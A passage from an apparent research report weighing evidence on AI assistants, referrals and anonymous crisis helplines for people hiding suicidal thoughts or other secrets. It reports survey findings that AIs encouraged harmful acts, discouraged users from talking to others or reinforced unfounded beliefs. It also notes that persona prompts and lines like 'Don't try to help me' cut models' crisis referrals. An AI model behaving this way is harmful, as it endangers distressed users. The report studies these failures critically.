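Telling someone is more valuable when the teenager is in acute danger, because a person who knows can stay with him and get him to a doctor. If he becomes suicidal, and this help adds 20 to the value of a good reaction, the possible gain from telling his parents rises to 24 while the possible loss stays at 12. Telling them is then worthwhile if the chance of a good reaction is above one in three, rather than three in four.

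The answer then depends largely on what hostile parents would do in an emergency. If they would take him to hospital however angry they were, even a bad reaction would leave him 8 better off than silence, so telling them would be worthwhile whatever the odds of a good reaction. If their anger would push him closer to suicide, the loss might rise to 48, and he would need a two-in-three chance of a good reaction. People who want an assistant to involve another person usually have the first kind of parent in mind, while Trans Lifeline's callers often fear the second.

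Suppose a teacher could give him the same help, and a bad reaction from the teacher would harm him by only 4. Telling the teacher would then be worthwhile if the chance of a good reaction were above one in seven. So even in an emergency, the person he tells doesn't have to be his father.

The formula compares telling now with never telling, but most people can also wait. Someone who keeps quiet today can still tell later, but telling can't be undone. Suppose the teenager is 17, safe for now, and due to leave home in a year. Another year of hiding would be a loss of 1, but once he has moved out, a bad reaction would be a loss of only 3, because his parents could no longer take away his home. If the chance of a good reaction is 80%, telling them now passes the test, with an expected gain of 0.8. Waiting a year has an expected gain of 1.6, even after subtracting the loss from hiding. He may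 also learn something useful while he waits, for example from how his parents talk about a gay cousin.

A 17-year-old who is safe has reason to wait before telling anyone, because disclosure can't be undone. If he has a plan to kill himself, the same reasoning favours telling someone tonight, because death can't be undone either and is far worse.

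## Do people who came to avoid people follow referrals?

An assistant's suggestion that a user tell someone does good only if the user follows it and telling someone helps. Most of the evidence concerns whether assistants make the suggestion at all, because researchers can test that by sending a model thousands of messages without involving any users. It is harder to find out what users do after reading a referral. That question matters more for users who hide something from other people, because someone who chose an AI to avoid people has a reason to ignore a referral.

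### When assistants refer

Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, took 42 symptoms from two standard questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety. They wrote five user messages for each symptom at each of four levels, from absent to severe. The insomnia messages range from "I've been sleeping well" to descriptions of lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. They sent all 840 messages to eight language models, and another model recorded whether each reply suggested a mental health professional, suggested another health professional such as a doctor, or gave a helpline's contact details. A team member trained in psychology checked 336 replies and agreed with at least 93% of the model's judgments on each kind of referral.

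All eight models made referrals far more often when a message contained any symptom, even a mild one. The rate rose more slowly from mild to severe symptoms, and for some models the rise was too small to detect. All eight also made a referral in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much", which may not describe a problem. Mental health first aid, which the researchers used as a guide, teaches helpers to consider how long a problem has lasted and how much it disrupts daily life. A user who gets the same suggestion after mentioning a bad night's sleep and later after mentioning suicidal thoughts has little reason to take it more seriously the second time.

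Nearly every message that implied suicidal thoughts drew a referral of some kind, but the models differed in where they sent the user. GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline and rarely mentioned a therapist, while three other models suggested mental health professionals more often than helplines. Replies to all 840 messages averaged 358 words, and helpline numbers appeared on average 66% of the way through. When Google's Gemma 3 12B included a number, about 885 words came before it. A distressed person may well stop reading before reaching the number.

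All eight models also made fewer referrals when the researchers gave them a description of a popular fantasy character to play, and for most of them the rate fell by more than half. Starting the message with a line such as "Don't try to help me" reduced referrals in nearly every model. Sophie Rottenberg's prompt for Harry did both, but ChatGPT referred her anyway. One of the fantasy characters was cheerful, hated demons and had a sadistic streak, so a therapist persona may have a different effect.

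Six of the eight were small open models, and the other two, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Today's leading assistants may behave differently. The questionnaires cover symptoms but not who knows about them, so the results don't show how a model would answer someone who adds that nobody else knows. Benson and colleagues counted only referrals to professionals and helplines, not suggestions to talk to a friend or relative.

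A reply can also make a referral and leave the user feeling that the conversation is over. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients talking to a chatbot. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. After each reply, the therapist or trainee noted whether it did what clinicians would expect.

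Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support from someone. Only 41% named a specific resource, and 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% at the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance at the first. A person who confides only in an AI would find such replies kind, but would keep being told to talk to someone else.

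The study tested one model, OLMo 2 32B, an open research model from 2025, so it doesn't show that assistants in general withdraw. It also can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of length, because every message added a risk factor. The model might stop inviting more conversation even after seven messages about a harmless topic such as cooking. It did improve in one way as the conversation went on, becoming more likely to acknowledge the danger openly. The participants were clinicians playing a part, so they could only make an informed guess about whether a suicidal user would feel dismissed.

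### What users report doing

The best evidence on what users do comes from a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had thought about suicide in that year. Most (71.3%) were already seeing a therapist, taking psychiatric medication or doing both. Only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional help.

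Participants could choose several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer said that professional help cost too much (30.7%) or wasn't available soon enough (29.2%). About a fifth (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, including one who worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's during a hospital stay. The questionnaire offered more reasons involving other people than practical ones, which may have affected the totals. But when participants picked their most important reason, 49.0% chose one involving other people and 18.8% chose a practical one. Many of them therefore resemble the Elon respondent with bipolar disorder, who had a therapist but told the chatbot more.

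Most (89.1%) said an AI had suggested professional or crisis support, and hardly any objected. But those who got the suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional after talking to the AI (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 people in 100 call a therapist, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means they are the same. A ratio of 2 would double the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the chance from 20% to 33%, not 40%. The interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If 20% of people would otherwise contact a professional, an interval from 0.66 to 1.86 means a chance between about 14% and about 32%. The survey therefore did not detect an effect, but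 it didn't rule out a useful or harmful one.

By contrast, people who more often reported suggestions to contact a friend, family member or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, with an odds ratio of 2.00 and an interval from 1.34 to 3.49. This ratio can't be compared directly with the one for suggesting a therapist, because the two measure different outcomes and phoning a friend is easier than finding a therapist. Varadarajan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same outcome for both, and found that suggesting a friend, relative or peer was more strongly linked to contacting a *professional* than suggesting a professional was.

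Even that doesn't show that the suggestion caused the contact. People answered the survey once, about the whole past year, so it can't establish whether the suggestion came before the contact. A woman who tells a chatbot that her sister is kind will probably be advised to ring her sister, but she was more likely to ring her anyway. People who did ring may also remember the suggestion better. Professional referrals, however, could look less useful than they are, because chatbots probably suggest a therapist most often to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to arrange an appointment. The strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already being in therapy, with an odds ratio of 2.33.

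People can also contact someone they trust without disclosing anything, such as by ringing a sister in a bad hour and talking about the weekend. Still, the result is a good reason to test asking users who in their lives might be supportive, as experts in Ajmani and colleagues' study recommended. It is a weaker reason to tell every user to ring a friend, because the friend may be the person they are hiding something from.

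In the survey, participants whose AI had more often promised confidentiality relied on it more. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and it was slightly stronger, at 0.33, for an AI that acted like a therapist. The promise may encourage reliance, or people who already rely on a chatbot may be the ones who ask it to promise. In either case, an assistant that wants to keep a confidence can listen without promising anything. Just over half of participants (54.0%) also reported that an AI had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. That figure combines all three, so the share who were discouraged from talking to other people must be smaller.

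Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide and partly want to go through with it. The reply with the best average ranking acknowledges what the user said and then gives standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed most about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers turned the rankings into a score from −3 to 3. Positive scores mean a preference for replies that give resources or bring in a human, and negative scores mean a preference for replies that stay with the user and respond to their situation. The average was 1.30 among participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them, and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. The people escalation is meant to protect therefore favored it least. But 0.07 is closer to indifference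 than opposition, and the score doesn't distinguish between giving a helpline number and having a human join the chat. Supporters of bringing in a person can also argue that people may dislike a measure that would save them. The rankings are better evidence of how these users might react, for instance by closing the window, than of what would keep them safe.

### Dealing with the reason first

None of these figures measure supported referrals, in which the assistant also helps the user with whatever stops them from acting. Two randomised trials have tested a very short, automated version.

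The first study took place in 2017 on Koko, an anonymous app whose users help one another rethink stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) covers 1,580 users whose posts the app had flagged as a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked roughly half of them how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% said "very likely".

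The others in that half got a menu of possible reasons. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%), having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%) and not trusting professionals (19.7%). Choosing a reason brought up a few sentences that acknowledged the worry had some merit before trying to correct it. Users worried about the police, for example, were told that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

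Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. Nearly three in five never answered. If none of them tried the services, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of about one extra person for every 23 who got the extra step.

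That result would be useful from something that takes so little effort, but there are reasons for caution. The study relied on users' own reports of what they did. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, a for-profit company. And people who had told the app that it was wrong and they weren't in crisis reported trying the services about as often as everyone else (40.7%). The researchers suggest that some of them were hiding a crisis, which is plausible among people who dislike intervention. Many users may also have counted opening a link as trying a service. The design also can't show which part worked, because only one group had to say how likely it was to seek help, and being asked may have been enough to produce the effect.

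*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt et al., 2024), a Dutch trial inspired by the first, came closer to settling this. It randomised 1,222 people who were taking an anonymous self-test on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. All had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. This time everyone had to say what was stopping them. Half then read a message written for their reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the rest read general advice.

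The tailored message made no detectable difference to whether people followed the link to the helpline. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message followed the link, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. The confidence interval makes a gain of more than about four percentage points unlikely. People who read the tailored message did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, averaging 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 for those who read the general advice.

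The trial that relied on people's reports found a benefit, while the one that recorded their clicks did not. Self-reports may have exaggerated the Koko intervention's effect. But a click in the first few minutes is a strict test, since someone who closes the page and rings two days later counts as a failure. Both results would also make sense if asking about the reason is what helps, because only one group was asked in the Koko trial and both groups were asked in the Dutch one.

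The Dutch figures also suggest that a short reply ending with one clear choice may lead more people to follow a referral than a well-argued reply with the helpline number two-thirds of the way down. Fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, the last screen had two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. About a third of those who finished followed the helpline link, or 22% of everyone randomised, even though the trial excluded the people most willing to make contact. The comparison is rough because people who volunteer for a study may be unusually cooperative.

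Neither trial was about secrets. In the Dutch one, 85 of the 772 chose "I'm scared that people will find out" as their main obstacle, which is too few for a useful separate comparison. More than twice as many thought their problems weren't serious enough. Similarly, 27.7% of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants said their concern hadn't seemed serious enough for professional help. An assistant would often be wrong to assume that a reluctant user fears exposure, so it should ask why they are reluctant.

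Messages like these also work only on mistaken beliefs. Koko's researchers deliberately chose worries that they could clear up in two or three sentences. A user who wrongly thinks that every call to a helpline brings the police may need only the correct fact, but such a message doesn't help a gay teenager who is right about his parents. A true average can also mislead, because a caller with a plan and the means to carry it out is more likely than most to have emergency services sent. The Elon respondent would need to know how this particular therapist would respond to these thoughts, which a menu can't provide.

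*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes the same approach at the moment people report suicidal thoughts. Two of the Koko researchers worked on it, and it too follows fixed if-then rules. An assistant built on a language model could ask who the user thinks will find out, and how, and then respond to that worry. It could also keep arguing with every reason the user gives, which a menu can't do. For someone who came to avoid pressure, that would be worse than a phone number alone.

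### Starting without talking to anyone

Some people may want help but dread the first conversation. In England, people with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to a public therapy service, NHS Talking Therapies, without seeing a doctor first. Some clinics use a chatbot on their websites, Limbic Access, to take these referrals. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared the change in referrals at clinics that adopted the chatbot with the change at clinics that kept their usual forms. There were 14 clinics in each group, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary of the study. Referrals rose by 15% at the clinics with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

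The rise was larger in some groups with reason to expect judgment. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, a radio summary, reports increases of 29% among ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people, though a large percentage increase in a small group can mean few people. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, supports the explanation. Its bisexual and gender-minority participants preferred to refer themselves because it felt anonymous and avoided judgment.

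Limbic Access isn't anonymous in this report's sense, however. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an earlier study of the tool, explains that the chatbot collects contact details, asks about symptoms and attaches the answers to the patient's referral. A person therefore sees everything the patient typed, but only afterwards. That delay may be enough for someone who can't bear to watch another person's face as they say it, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't want the clinic to know. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, a patient who reports suicidal intent is also directed to emergency services while the clinic receives a crisis alert. A patient who knows this and fears hospital may not report suicidal intent.

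The study has weaknesses too. Everyone listed as an author on the preprint works for Limbic, which sells the chatbot. Clinics weren't randomly assigned to use it, so those that adopted it may also have been doing other things to attract patients. A referral is only a request for therapy. Everyone who made one had already gone to a clinic's website to look for help, unlike people who turn to ChatGPT because it isn't a clinic.

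Lee and colleagues (2020) describe a chatbot "mediator" that encourages people to talk about themselves in depth and then passes what they said to a mental health professional. The user would not have to say the hardest thing twice. Whether this helps or exposes them depends on who decides what to send. A user who reads the summary, deletes anything they don't want to share and sends it themselves is disclosing in writing. But if the chatbot mentions the professional only after the user has come to trust it, they may justifiably feel tricked. An ordinary assistant can already offer the safer version by helping a user write a short note that they can hand to a doctor, send from their own account or throw away.

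### Whether it helps to act

Studies of referrals mostly stop once the user has made contact, so evidence about what happens next has to come from other research. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes interviews with 155 people who had used the American crisis line for veterans. Nearly 83% of those who had been suicidal said that the contact helped stop them from killing themselves. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the crisis line had referred all 155 to a suicide prevention team. The interviews would have missed people who hung up or refused any further help.

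People often seek further help after the first contact. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, lists an American study in which 44% of the callers a helpline referred went on to use mental health care.

Someone can also see a professional and still hide what matters, as Rottenberg did with her therapist. A study that counted contact with a professional would have recorded her as a success. For a user with a secret, a better measure would be whether they told the professional anything they had been hiding, and whether they were glad of it some months later. If a user already has a therapist, an assistant would therefore help more by asking what the therapist doesn't know and why than by recommending therapy again.

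## What anonymous helplines show

Anonymous helplines are the closest human precedent for an AI confidant. Callers can usually speak without giving a name or making an appointment, and the listener is a stranger outside their social circle. Researchers have also had decades to study what happens to callers afterwards.

The comparison between helplines and AI assistants has limits, mainly because a helpline caller is already talking to a person. Helplines also run short of people, whereas an assistant answers at any hour. Lifeline, Australia's national crisis line, left one call in five unanswered in 2021, according to *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*. Someone who calls back will often reach a volunteer who knows nothing about the last call, while an assistant may remember what the user wrote last week.

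### Who calls, and what they hold back

Many people who ring a crisis line already have professional help. Gould's 2025 article is mainly about 437 adults who rang the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the American line now called 988, while suicidal in 2020 or 2021. Of these, 45% were seeing a therapist or another mental health professional. Some probably rang because it was late and their therapist was unavailable. Others may have wanted to tell a stranger what they kept from their therapist, much as the Elon respondent tells a chatbot. The interviewers asked about treatment, earlier attempts and what the counsellor did, but they didn't ask who else knew about the suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how many callers were telling somebody for the first time.

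About a third of contacts with 988 since its launch in July 2022 have been texts or chats, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. A teenager whose parents are in the next room can type without being overheard. Gould cites earlier surveys in which under-18s reported better results from the Lifeline's chat service than older users did, and younger users of a separate text line were also more likely to find it helpful. Typing seems to suit the young people who try it, though these surveys don't show that they prefer it to the telephone.

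Even anonymous callers may not disclose suicidal thoughts. Joiner (2007) reports a follow-up study in which researchers rang people whom crisis centres had not treated as suicidal. Of these, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first called, but only 27 said they had told the crisis worker. The centres had not assessed any of the 52 for risk, so some of the other 25 might have told the worker if asked.

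Helplines also don't attract everyone who wants to talk anonymously. When Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, surveyed adults under 50 about where they look for support, far more named generative AI than the 988 hotline, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. In Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support*, she points out that 988 is already free, open all day and night, and available by text and chat, so convenience can't fully explain AI's appeal. One remaining difference is that a person answers 988, and that person might judge the caller or, as many people in another recent survey feared, have them taken to hospital.

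### Whether callers feel better

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, covers 1,085 suicidal people who called eight American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Callers rated their own state at the start and end of the call, and on average their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell. The researchers interviewed 380 callers (35%) again within three weeks. Hopelessness and pain had fallen further by then, but intent to die had not, and 43% had thought about suicide again. The best predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour was how strongly the caller still wanted to die when the call ended. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) found that distress also fell during the call and in the following weeks among 1,617 people calling about other crises. About half took part in the follow-up.

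In the 2025 study, 97.7% of callers said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Still, 40.8% had suicidal thoughts again between the call and the interview, which took place an average of 13 days later.

These 437 people probably had better calls than most. Counsellors asked for permission at the end of the call, so the study left out anyone who had already hung up. They did not ask callers who needed emergency services. Callers also had to let a researcher ring them back, so the study probably missed many of those who cared most about staying anonymous.

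Chat users were less positive. In an earlier survey that Gould cites, two-thirds of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. The survey method may explain part of the gap, because chat users filled in an automated survey, and it is easier to say on a form than to an interviewer that a conversation didn't help. The chat figures may be the better guide to AI, since most people confide in it by typing.

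In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues had monitors listen silently to 1,431 calls to an American network of crisis centres, so that they would not have to rely on callers' opinions. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that callers improved on average, but on many measures the monitors heard no significant change. In 50.5% of calls, the helper never asked about suicidal thoughts. The helper fell below a minimum standard in 15.6% of calls, for example by showing no empathy or respect, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Practice may have improved since then. When other researchers monitored calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014, helpers at centres in the national Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres.

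Mishara's team later monitored 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec. They rated urgency on a seven-point scale that ran from thinking about suicide with no plan to having decided to die within a day by an available method. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 8% and stayed the same in 76%. This is much less encouraging than the 97.7% of Lifeline callers who said they got help, but both results can be right, because a caller may feel less alone and be grateful for the call even if his plan hasn't changed.

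Hoffberg and colleagues looked for every English-language study published between 1990 and May 2018 that measured whether crisis lines work. They found 33, only two of which were randomised trials, and judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Many had no comparison group, lost many callers before the follow-up or left out those in most danger. The reviewers conclude that high-quality evidence that crisis lines work is lacking, though the existing studies mostly suggest short-term relief.

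In the one study rated at low risk of bias, older people in Hong Kong who had used a telephone helpline died by suicide 2.6 times as often as older people in general. People who use a helpline tend to be in trouble already, so this doesn't mean that the helpline harmed them. To find out whether it helped, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without it.

In the newest research on 988, Vishal Patel and colleagues used US deaths from 1999 to mid-2022 to predict how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if the line had not launched. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, the model predicted 39,901 deaths by the end of 2024, and there were 35,529, or 11% fewer. In the ten states where calls rose most, deaths were 18% below the prediction. AJMC (2026) reports that the fall was smaller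 among people over 65, who use the line less, and that suicides among young people in England did not fall in the same way.

This is the best sign so far that a crisis line may save lives on a large scale. But in the ten states where use grew least, deaths were still about 11% below the prediction, so growth in calls can't explain most of the fall. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that states where use grew most may also have spent more on suicide prevention in general.

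Better data may be slow to arrive. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that the government mainly measures 988 by how many contacts it handles and how quickly. Centres know little about what support callers later received or how they fared, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

### Listening and solving problems

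Supporters of both keeping the confidence and the bridge view want to know whether callers do better when someone only listens or also helps with the problem. Samaritans volunteers mostly listen. In a survey that Gould cites, people who had contacted the charity said they felt less alone, less afraid and more hopeful afterwards, and had a stronger wish to live. The survey supports listening, but it had no comparison group and doesn't show that listening is enough.

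Gould's 2025 study measured both connection and problem-solving. Callers rated how well the counsellor had listened, empathised and made them feel less alone, and how much the counsellor had worked with them as a partner on their situation. Higher ratings on either scale were associated with better results. Callers who gave the highest ratings for connection had a bit less than half the odds of suicidal thoughts returning, compared with those who gave the lowest. For problem-solving, the odds were about 60% lower. The difference between the scales is too small to favour one style, particularly since callers who rated a counsellor highly on one tended to do so on the other. Callers who felt better may also have remembered the counsellor more kindly.

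A randomised trial gives firmer evidence. Gould and colleagues introduced a suicide intervention course at Lifeline centres in stages and monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. Trained counsellors were more likely to explore the caller's reasons for living and any doubts about dying. They were no more likely to ask about suicide plans or earlier attempts, so more thorough questioning about risk probably doesn't explain the benefit.

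None of these studies randomly assigned callers to a volunteer who only listened, but they suggest that a volunteer can work on a problem with a caller and still listen well, as long as the caller takes part. Helping with a problem is also different from urging someone to tell their family. A counsellor can help a man plan how to get through the night without asking him to tell his wife anything.

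### What callers do with a referral

About half of the 437 callers remembered the counsellor referring them to mental health services. They did not detectably differ from the others in how often their suicidal thoughts returned, or in how much they credited the call with helping them and keeping them alive. Making a plan with the counsellor for the next crisis seemed to matter more. Of the callers who had made one, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of those who hadn't.

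One reason may be that many people don't follow the referral. For *National suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 376 suicidal callers and 278 other callers about two weeks after their calls in 2006 and 2007. Roughly half of those referred to mental health care had used it. Hoffberg and colleagues put the figure for referrals of every kind at 41.9%.

Referral use varied widely around this average. Of callers already in treatment, 76.7% used a mental health referral, though for them this may have meant no more than keeping their next appointment. Only 26.1% of callers not in treatment entered care through a referral within that time. Money was one obstacle, since 59.6% of callers with health insurance used the referral, compared with 35.6% of those without it. Neither depression nor the level of suicide risk predicted who would use it. Some callers who did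 not use the referral found help elsewhere, including a quarter of the 151 suicidal callers in that group.

Uptake was much higher at the American crisis line for veterans, which serves as an entry point to the veterans' health service. Researchers matched the line's 2010 records with the medical files of 13,444 callers it had referred. Most received in-person care within a week, including 71% of those who had not used the health service in the previous five years. The researchers could match only about two-thirds of eligible referrals, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But a veteran referred to a service already open to them has fewer obstacles than someone who has to find a therapist and a way to pay.

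Some crisis centres ring suicidal callers back. Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 callers who received such calls from six centres in *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*. Of those interviewed, 80% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. The veterans' line and the follow-up calls both depend on knowing who the caller is or how to reach them. Hoffberg and colleagues note that this conflicts with the tradition of anonymity on crisis lines. Callers who want to stay hidden and won't leave a number miss the help that a follow-up call could give them.

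### People who call again and again

Most helplines are meant to help people through a crisis, not to become their regular confidant. Samaritans, for example, aims to give one-off support, yet many people call it repeatedly, according to *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*. These frequent callers are the nearest thing helplines offer to evidence on substitution, in which confiding in an AI replaces human contact the user would otherwise have had.

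*Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) brings together several studies of people who call helplines often. In one, Matthew Spittal and colleagues analysed about 412,000 calls to Lifeline in Australia between December 2011 and May 2013, using encrypted telephone numbers to tell callers apart. They defined frequent callers as people who averaged two calls every three days for more than a week, a rate of about 20 calls a month. These people were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls. On average, each rang about 95 times in 18 months, while other callers rang fewer than two times.

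In a survey of 69 frequent callers to Lifeline, 86% said they regularly called to let the service know how they were feeling, and 59% said they had nobody else to talk to. Only 39% were in an immediate crisis. Nineteen gave longer interviews, and their reasons for continuing to call included anonymity and unlimited access. A separate study followed 713 patients with symptoms of depression. The 16 who used helplines at least weekly were more likely than the rest to live alone and to be troubled by not having a confidant.

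Frequent callers use more professional care, which suggests that helplines aren't replacing it. The 16 patients were more likely to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to go to emergency departments. It is harder to tell whether calling replaces friends. Lonely people have more reason to call, and people who can always call may make less effort to meet others. Studies that compare frequent callers with others can't separate these effects. Pirkis and colleagues think that anonymity and unlimited calls reinforce the habit, and some interviewees said they couldn't resist the urge to call.

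Aves Middleton and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that researchers had tested two approaches to frequent callers: limiting the number and length of their calls, and giving each of them a particular worker. Both showed promise in reducing calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of the studies were small or unrepresentative, and more than two-thirds dated from before 2000. A caller who rings less often frees the line for other people, but may not have found anyone else to talk to.

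Pirkis and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A frequent caller would give a name, speak to the same trained worker at agreed times, set goals and perhaps call less often over time. The worker could also coordinate with the caller's doctor. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, and they warn that callers might use the new service as well as the old one.

### Stop It Now and the reThink chatbot

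Sexual thoughts about children are so stigmatized that someone who worries about having them may expect to lose their family and job if anyone finds out, even if they have never harmed a child. Stop It Now, a British service run by the child protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation, offers such people free, anonymous advice by telephone, email and online chat. It also helps people who have looked at sexual images of children and want to stop.

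Between March 2022 and August 2023, a chatbot called reThink directed people from the British version of Pornhub to Stop It Now. When someone entered a search term linked to sexual images of children, the chatbot appeared with a warning, then told them that the material was illegal and offered information about the service. It gave prewritten replies and did not use generative AI. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues counted how many users reached each step.

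| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning and chatbot shown | about 2.8 million |
| Requests for more information or services | 1,656 |
| Visits to the Stop It Now website from the chatbot | 490 |
| Identified contacts with the helpline | 68, from 46 people |

The chatbot received about one request for information for every 1,700 times it appeared. About three in ten requests led to a visit to the website, and 46 people contacted the helpline, about one for every 11 visits. The helpline count is probably too low because the charity could identify only people who mentioned a chatbot or a warning, though some of them may have seen one on a different site.

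The first step looks worse than it is, partly because the 2.8 million figure counts browsing sessions, so one person could appear many times. The partners' records also disagree about the total, and some of the search terms, such as "young teen", were ambiguous. Most importantly, nobody in that row had come to Pornhub to confide in anyone, whereas the people in the Dutch self-test trial had already begun to think about their problem. The drop from 1,656 requests to 46 callers is more relevant to an assistant, since these users had at least asked about help.

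Timing probably explains some of that drop. People used the chatbot most at around 10 pm, but the helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Fridays, and it stayed closed all weekend. Live chat had even shorter hours. Someone who felt ready to talk on a Saturday night had to wait until Monday to reach the helpline.

The chatbot also handled typed conversations badly. About 80% of its users clicked buttons, which usually worked, but it responded appropriately in only half of the typed conversations that Scanlan and colleagues could read. It used prewritten replies and could not distinguish serious messages from jokes. Many of the people typing were angry that the site had blocked their search, and some were joking, but one asked why they liked young girls. That may have been the first time this person had asked anyone.

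Some people who reached the helpline were terrified that the police would come. Others wanted staff to remove the warning so they could keep searching, and a few called only to waste time. But some asked for help to change their behaviour, and several returned for more help. Even small numbers mattered to the charity, since about a fifth of new visitors to its website came through the chatbot.

The warnings may have done more to interrupt searches than to bring people to the helpline. Of the sessions that triggered a warning, 82% triggered only one. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation says one message was enough to stop illegal searches in those sessions. Scanlan and colleagues are more cautious, because a person who stopped searching on Pornhub may have gone to another site. They also had no data from before the warnings began, although illegal searches did fall while the warnings and chatbot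 were in place.

### What carries over to an AI

The helpline practice of asking directly about suicide should be easy for an AI assistant to adopt. Human helpers did not ask in half of the calls Mishara's team monitored, perhaps because the question is uncomfortable. A developer can train an assistant to ask whenever a conversation gives it reason to.

The relief that callers describe may carry over to an assistant less well than practical help, such as planning for the next crisis, which depends less on who gives it. Part of Gould's measure of connection was whether the counsellor made the caller feel less alone, and callers have some reason to feel that way because another person has stayed on the line. An assistant can write the same sentences, but helpline studies can't show whether they bring the same relief when they come from software.

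An assistant could also avoid problems that reThink's designers had to work around by checking, before it suggests a service, whether the service is open and whether the user can type instead of speaking. If the service is closed, the assistant can help the user plan for the hours until it opens. Scanlan and colleagues recommend moving users directly from the chatbot to a live chat with a person, though someone keeping a secret may prefer to start again with a stranger who hasn't read the earlier conversation.

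Follow-up could work better with an AI than on a helpline. A crisis centre needs a telephone number to ring someone the next day, but an assistant that remembers the conversation can follow up without knowing the user's name or contacting anyone. It can ask whether the user rang the service they discussed and, if not, what went wrong, though only if the user comes back.

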